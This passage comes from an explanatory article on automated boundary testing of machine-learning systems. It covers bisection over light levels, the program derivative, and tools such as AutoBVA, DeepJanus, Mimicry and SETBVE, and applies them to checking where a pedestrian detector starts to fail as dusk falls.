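Scores on generated night pictures were a much better guide to scores on real ones. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to turn the outlines of objects in daytime street scenes into night scenes. Across the 40 models tested, scores on these pictures correlated at 0.85 with scores on real night photographs, more than twice the correlation for ordinary daytime scores. About 500 generated pictures were enough for a stable result. The method keeps the layout of the scene but paints a new pedestrian into each old outline.

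A developer can use a high correlation to choose between models, but not to predict their recall on the road. If every model scored half as much on synthetic pictures as on real ones, the correlation would still be 1. Dünkel and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. Their test classifier was more accurate in generated weather than on real photographs of such weather, even at the highest strengths. Its accuracy in generated weather stayed at about 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and then declined. They suspect that the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise. The generated weather may also have been too mild.

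Neither correlation study covers dusk. Checking whether edited pictures predict failures at dusk would require, for each scene, a real dusk picture and a daytime picture edited to look like dusk. Equal recall on the two sets would not show that the detector misses the same pedestrians in both. Suppose it misses 30 of 200 pedestrians in the real dusk pictures and 30 in the edited ones, so recall is 85% on each set. If only 8 pedestrians are missed in both, that is not many more than the 4.5 expected by chance, and 22 of the 30 misses in the edited pictures would be pedestrians the detector finds in the real ones.

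## Searching automatically for inputs where the answer changes

A test at twelve light levels may show that a detector finds a pedestrian at 16 lux and misses her at 5, but not where between those levels the answer changes. A search program can narrow down that point by using each answer to choose the next picture. Researchers have built such searches for ordinary functions, for classifiers with a few numerical inputs and for classifiers of small pictures. None of the published experiments described here tested fading light, so the dusk examples below use invented numbers.

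### Bisection between day and night

The simplest search is bisection. It starts with two pictures of the same scene, one in daylight where the detector finds the pedestrian and one at night where it misses her. The program tests a picture halfway between them, then keeps the half of the range whose ends still give different answers.

Because light levels work best on a logarithmic scale, the point halfway between *a* and *b* lux is √(*ab*). Suppose the range runs from 1,000 lux to 0.1 lux, and the detector loses the pedestrian at 5 lux, as in the evening graph. The first midpoint is 10 lux, where the detector finds her, so the change must lie between 10 and 0.1 lux. It misses her at 1 lux and at 3.2 lux, then finds her at 5.6. Four tests have narrowed the range to between 5.6 and 3.2 lux. The range began as four powers of ten, so after *n* tests its ends differ by a factor of

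10<sup>4/2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>

After ten tests the factor is about 1.01, which places the change to within 1%.

That precision is partly false, because close to the threshold a little sensor noise can make the detector miss a pedestrian it would otherwise find. A second search on the same scene might therefore end at a different light level. The tester can instead run the detector on, say, 20 pictures at each level and look for the level at which it finds the pedestrian in half of them.

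Bisection also needs a picture at each light level it selects. If the light halves every five minutes, a fixed camera taking one picture a minute covers the same range in 66 minutes with 67 pictures. After six or seven tests, bisection has narrowed the change to two consecutive pictures and can go no further. Running the detector on all 67 is better, since this takes little computation once the pictures exist. Bisection is more useful when each picture takes time to make, as in a simulator.

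A bigger problem is that bisection finds only one crossing. Suppose the detector loses the pedestrian between 100 and 20 lux, finds her again below 20, and loses her for good at 0.8. The program tests 10 lux (found), then 1 lux (found), then 0.32 lux (missed), and settles on 0.8. It never tests a picture between 20 and 100 lux, so it misses the first failure. If the detector still found her at 0.1 lux, both ends of the range would give the same answer and the search could not start.

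The tester can reduce this risk by running the twelve levels first and bisecting wherever two neighbouring levels give different answers. In this example the detector finds the pedestrian at 160 lux, misses her at 50 and finds her again at 16, so the program would search between 160 and 50 lux and between 50 and 16. It would still miss a failure that starts and ends between two neighbouring levels. The severity sweeps of Pettersen and Zhu can also miss such a failure if their steps are too wide, but they start at the mild end, so they are more likely to catch the first failure.

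### Measuring how sharply the answer changes

For programs with many inputs and many boundaries, a search needs a way to compare one pair of inputs with another. Dobslaw and colleagues use the program derivative, which is the distance between two outputs divided by the distance between their inputs:

PD(*a*, *b*) = *d*<sub>o</sub>(*P*(*a*), *P*(*b*)) / *d*<sub>i</sub>(*a*, *b*)

Here *P*(*a*) is the program's output for input *a*, and the tester chooses the two distance measures, *d*<sub>o</sub> for outputs and *d*<sub>i</sub> for inputs.

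Their example is a much-copied function that converts a byte count into readable text. It returns "99.9 kB" for 99,949 bytes and "100.0 kB" for 99,950. They measure the distance between outputs as the difference in text length, which is one character here. The inputs are also 1 apart, so the derivative is 1/1 = 1. For 99,949 and 99,951, the function returns the same two texts but the inputs are 2 apart, so the derivative is 1/2 = 0.5. The pair with the higher derivative locates the boundary more exactly.

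The same measure could help distinguish a sudden drop in the detector's confidence at dusk from a smooth decline. Here the output is the confidence score, and the distance between inputs is measured in powers of ten of light. If a switch at 10 lux lowers the score by 0.15, two pictures on either side of it whose light levels differ by a factor of ten give a derivative of 0.15, while two that differ by a factor of 1.01 give about 35. If the score instead declines steadily by 0.15 per power of ten, both pairs give a derivative of 0.15. Noise limits the method, because a random difference of 0.02 between the scores of the two closest pictures would by itself give a derivative of almost 5.

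### AutoBVA

AutoBVA, the tool by Dobslaw and colleagues, uses this measure to look for boundaries in programs that take whole numbers as inputs. It needs neither the source code nor a specification.

The tool starts from a random input. If it sampled uniformly from all positive 64-bit whole numbers, about nine in ten would have 19 digits, and it would almost never try a number like 18. So it varies the number of leading zeros in the binary form to make small and large numbers come up often, much like spacing light levels logarithmically. In a preliminary experiment, sampling uniformly did far worse.

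From the starting point, AutoBVA can search in two ways. Local neighbour sampling adds 1 to each input and subtracts 1 from it, and records any pair whose outputs differ in length. Boundary crossing search picks one input and one direction and takes longer and longer steps. For a function that builds dates, it might start at 13 February 2022 and move the day back to 12, 10, 6 and −2. Day −2 causes an error, so the program bisects between 6 and −2 until it reaches the valid day 1 and the neighbouring invalid day 0.

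Finally, the tool sorts the pairs by whether both outputs are valid, one is an error or both are errors. It groups similar pairs within each class and shows the tester one example from each group.

The grouping matters because the number of pairs is a poor measure of how much a search has found. In ten-minute runs on the date function, neighbour sampling found an average of 4,352 pairs, which covered 5 of the 11 groups. Crossing search found an average of 897 pairs, but these covered 7.5 groups on average. The team also ran AutoBVA for 30 seconds on each of 613 functions and function variants from Julia's core library, and each kind of search found pairs in about 72% of them.

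What counts as a boundary depends on how the distance between outputs is measured. AutoBVA compares only the lengths of the output texts, so it reports the change from "9B" to "10B", which is of little interest, and misses an error message in which only the position changes, from 7 to 8.

The tool doesn't show whether a boundary is a fault. For example, it found that a program that classifies body mass index moves straight from "underweight" to "severely obese" when the weight of a person 1 cm tall rises from 0 to 1 kg. The arithmetic is right, but the problem is that the program accepts a height of 1 cm. None of the four programs that the team studied closely had a formal specification, so the team could not say which boundaries were faults.

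### Classifiers with a few inputs

The ML Boundary Spanning Algorithm, which Dobslaw and Feldt introduced in 2024, adapts this search to trained classifiers. In each round the program picks two classes at random and takes one training example from each. It makes slightly altered copies until it has ten pairs, then runs an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters the pairs and keeps the better ones. The score is the program derivative with a small constant *δ* added to the input distance, so that the program never divides by zero:

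*d*<sub>out</sub> / (*d*<sub>in</sub> + *δ*)

The output distance is 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they don't. While the two members stay in different classes, the only way to raise the score is to bring them closer together. The search stops when they differ by less than a thousandth of the data's range on every input. For the Titanic dataset, the result might be two imaginary passengers a few weeks apart in age, only one of whom the model classifies as a survivor.

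A search could find the same stretch of boundary repeatedly, so the algorithm can also spread its pairs out. It keeps a set of 10 or 20 pairs. When the algorithm finds a new pair, it swaps it for the existing pair that is closest to its two nearest neighbours, and keeps the swap if the set as a whole becomes more spread out.

Dobslaw and Feldt tested this on decision trees up to seven questions deep, one for each of their seven datasets. On a dataset of iris flowers, with a set of ten pairs, the average combined distance from a pair to its two nearest neighbours rose from 2.23 to 5.22. Across all the datasets and both set sizes, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, and the spacing became more even. The search maximises this distance, so the rise shows that the method works as intended. It doesn't show that the extra spread helps a tester find faults, a question Dobslaw and Feldt leave to studies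 with real testers.

They also suggest measuring how far each boundary pair lies from the nearest training examples, because a model's boundary is more doubtful where it had little training data. For dusk images, this would identify crossings at light levels with few training images.

Zhu and Bayley had already used bisection on classifiers in 2021. Operations that turn existing test inputs into new ones, such as raising one value by a fixed amount or taking the midpoint of two inputs, are what they call datamorphisms. They combined these operations into three strategies and tested the strategies on 48 models, 16 each for datasets of red wines, mushrooms and bank customers. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

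| Strategy | How it works | Attempts that found a boundary pair | Model runs per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random target | Picks two inputs at random and bisects between them if their classes differ | 31% | 13 |
| Directed walk | Changes one feature step by step until the class changes, then bisects | 22% | 24 |
| Random walk | Changes a randomly chosen feature at each step until the class changes, then bisects | 50% | 43 |

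Random walks succeeded most often but needed the most runs per pair, mainly because they took 92 runs per pair on the mushroom models. Directed walks found a pair in only 4% of attempts on those models, because at least two features usually have to change to make an edible mushroom poisonous. Similarly, a detector might work at dusk in dry weather and in rain at noon but fail on rainy evenings. A search that changed only the light in a dry scene, or only the rain at noon, would find nothing.

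Finding no boundary can also be a sign of a bad model. Two of the bank models predicted that every customer would stay with the bank, so none of the strategies found a pair. Similarly, a detector that never detects a pedestrian has no boundary between detecting and missing one.

### From numbers to pictures

These methods are hard to apply to photographs because two photographs have no obvious midpoint. The search has to move through realistic pictures, but averaging a noon picture and a midnight picture pixel by pixel gives a double exposure, with hard noon shadows beneath glowing street lamps.

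DeepJanus, an early tool for this kind of search, changes a description of the picture and then redraws the picture. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, used it on a classifier of handwritten digits and on a simulated car that learned from a human driver to keep its lane. For a digit, DeepJanus traces the pen strokes as smooth curves, moves their control points, and converts the result back into a 28 × 28 pixel image. For the car, it moves the points that determine the road's shape.

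DeepJanus evolves pairs of inputs. In each generation, it makes small changes to the more promising pairs and scores the results. A pair scores well if its two members are similar, if it differs from pairs already in an archive, and if it is close to the "frontier", where the system handles one member correctly and the other wrongly. It also replaces some of the weakest pairs with new ones to keep the search from getting stuck.

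Riccio and Tonella then ask whether the frontier lies among valid inputs, the ones the system ought to handle. If a classifier misreads a "5" only when people can't read it either, it passes. They had 20 people judge the digits and compared the roads with design guidelines for American highways. Nearly all the frontier roads for a well-trained lane-keeping system broke the guidelines, but many of those for a poorly trained one were valid. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian detector passes if it misses pedestrians only in light dimmer than its operational design domain covers.

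DeepJanus's model of a driving scene includes the weather and the light as well as the road. Riccio and Tonella could therefore have let the program dim the light as well as bend the road, but for simplicity they set every scene on a clear day.

### Steering a generative model

DeepJanus changes a description of the input, and someone has to design that description first. This is practical for pen strokes but not for photographs of dogs. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model instead. Its tool, Mimicry, relies on StyleGAN, a network that turns lists of numbers into pictures. Like CycleGAN, StyleGAN learns to make realistic pictures from the feedback of a second network trained to spot fakes. The numbers come in layers, and the early layers mostly control shape, the middle ones texture and the late ones colour.

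Mimicry first generates a picture of a chosen class, such as the digit 5, and checks that the classifier under test recognises it. It then looks at the classifier's second choice. If that is 6, the program generates a 6 and mixes the two lists of numbers:

*w*′ = *κ* *w*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *κ*) *w*<sub>g</sub>

where *w*<sub>0</sub> belongs to the 5 and *w*<sub>g</sub> to the 6. Each layer has its own weight *κ*, so the new picture can take its shape mostly from the 5 and its texture mostly from the 6. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights until the classifier finds the two classes almost equally likely. It tries to minimise the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.89, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02.

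The team compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and Sinvad. Sinvad is an older tool that also uses a generative model, but it changes its numbers at random, without aiming for a particular class. Each tool could run the classifier up to 15,000 times per picture. Mimicry's pictures were generally closer to an even split between two classes, but its lead over Sinvad on handwritten digits was not statistically significant.

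Mimicry was also better at staying on the boundary it started from. Weißl and colleagues count a picture as having escaped if the original class is no longer among the classifier's two most likely answers. At most 7% of Mimicry's pictures escaped on any dataset, compared with up to 59% for Sinvad and 28% for DeepJanus. But Mimicry was slower, taking about 80 seconds for 15,000 runs on the small pictures and nearly seven minutes on the largest, whereas Sinvad took between 3 and 8 seconds.

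About 20 people per dataset then looked at ten pictures from each tool and marked every class they recognised. A picture counted as valid for a person if they recognised any of the dataset's classes in it. The last two columns show how often people recognised one of the two classes that the picture was meant to lie between.

| Dataset | Valid, Mimicry | Valid, Sinvad | Intended class, Mimicry | Intended class, Sinvad |
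|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.5% | 79.0% | 88.2% | 62.8% |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 94.4% | 75.7% | 69.7% | 48.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 86.5% | 67.3% | 56.5% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 80.3% | 58.9% | 55.9% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet (ten animal classes) | 71.1% | 70.7% | 25.2% | 30.7% |

DeepJanus, which works only on the first three datasets, scored between 79% and 83% for validity. Mimicry's results get worse as the pictures get more complex. On ImageNet, people recognised an intended class in Mimicry's images only a quarter of the time, less often than for Sinvad, which mostly blurs the original. The ImageNet pictures are only 128 pixels wide and show one main object each, so a street scene with several pedestrians would probably be harder.

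Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, replaced the evolutionary search with bisection. They look for the smallest share of the second class that changes the classifier's answer, while requiring the new picture to stay similar to the original. They also pull the numbers behind each picture towards their average before mixing, a technique called truncation:

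*w*′ = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*)

With *ψ* = 1 nothing changes. Lower values give more typical and usually more realistic pictures, but less variety.

For handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 boundary pictures without truncation and 20 of 25 with *ψ* = 0.6, and the number of starting points needed per accepted picture fell from 46 to 23. For small photographs, *ψ* = 0.5 worked best, with 7 starting points per accepted picture instead of 21 without truncation. The researchers favour an adaptive version that lowers *ψ* only as far as necessary. It needed only 11 starting points per accepted picture on digits but 20 on the photographs, hardly better than no truncation. A tester would have to tune the setting for each kind of picture.

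### Covering more boundaries and explaining them

Tools for ordinary software have also advanced. In her licentiate thesis, *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries*, Akbarova (2026) argues that searching for the sharpest changes produces many near-copies of the same boundary. Her tool SETBVE sorts pairs of inputs into cells by features of their behaviour, such as output length, and keeps the pair with the highest program derivative in each cell. On the body mass index program, AutoBVA found only a few pairs along the boundary between "normal" and "overweight", while SETBVE traced it over a wide range of heights and weights.

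Akbarova reports in *SETBVE* that the method filled up to 90 percentage points more of the cells than the baseline did in tests on 30 functions. The pairs it found tended to be less sharp. For a pedestrian detector, the cells might be combinations of light source, weather and distance.

Akbarova's second tool, ABEX, handles inputs such as passwords and email addresses, for which "a slightly different input" has no obvious meaning. A language model writes instructions for producing new pairs, and the tool tries them and reports the results to the model. Useless instructions do little harm because they just fail to produce good pairs. On 20 functions, the tool found boundaries in text and lists as well as in numbers, for a few dollars per run.

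A tester also has to understand a pair before acting on it. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) studied whether explanations written by a language model would help. In a survey, 27 software professionals rated explanations of 20 boundary pairs from four functions, and six of them also gave interviews. Most ratings were favourable, but one false statement was enough to lower an explanation's scores for usefulness as well as correctness. Participants asked for more examples from both sides of each boundary.

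False explanations of a vision model's errors would be harder to spot. If a language model gives the wrong reason why a function rejects day 0, a programmer can check the code. If it attributes a missed pedestrian to headlamp glare, the tester has no such code to read, but could test the explanation by rendering the scene again with the headlamps off.

### What a search through nightfall would need

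A search for boundary pairs needs a sensible measure of distance between pictures, and the obvious choice, Euclidean distance between pixel values, works badly. In a grey picture of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255, erasing a pedestrian who covers 4,000 pixels, each 50 units different from the background, gives a distance of 50 × √4,000, or about 3,200. Dimming the whole picture by 5 units, which hardly anyone would notice, gives 5 × √2,073,600 = 7,200. By this measure, the picture without the pedestrian is closer to the original than the slightly darker one.

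Data with only a few columns can cause similar trouble. Dobslaw and Feldt report distances reaching hundreds of thousands on a census dataset, so one column of large numbers probably outweighs the rest.

For nightfall, the tester can avoid the problem by keeping the scene fixed and measuring the distance between two images as their difference in light level, with a separate variable for the street lamps.

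The models in these studies, apart from the lane-keeping system, are classifiers, so testing a detector also requires a new output distance. The simplest choice is to follow one pedestrian and record 1 if the detector finds her and 0 if it misses her.

A search can also lead to pairs where the answer changes because of a flaw in the pictures, such as a dark coat that the simulator drew without any noise or a pedestrian that a generative model turned into a smudge at medium strength. A person would therefore still have to look at the final pairs.

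Faults are easier to identify at nightfall than in digit images. A pedestrian remains a pedestrian as the light fades, so any change in the model's answer within the operational design domain means it is wrong on one side of the change. When a 5 gradually turns into a 6, the answer has to change somewhere, and a boundary pair is a fault only if the change comes in the wrong place. On Weißl and colleagues' handwritten digits, people recognised the original digit 46% of the time and the target digit 42%, so on average the classifier was undecided about where people were too, which is hardly a fault.

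Even so, one wrong answer doesn't necessarily violate a requirement. If the specification requires 90% recall at 5 lux, the detector may stop detecting one pedestrian in ten before the light falls to 5 lux. The tester therefore needs the crossing points for many scenes. Each scene takes two tests for the ends of the range and ten for the bisection, so 600 scenes take 7,200 runs of the detector. Testing every scene at twelve fixed levels takes the same number of runs and can also reveal dips, so fixed levels are better for measuring recall.

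Bisection is better at revealing a switch. In the earlier example of a step, recall fell from 90% to 75% at 10 lux, so about 90 of the 600 scenes would cross at almost exactly that level. If recall fell smoothly by the same amount over four powers of ten, the 90 crossings would spread across that range, and probably none would be within 1% of 10 lux. A tight cluster of crossings would therefore be a strong reason to look for a threshold in the camera or the software.
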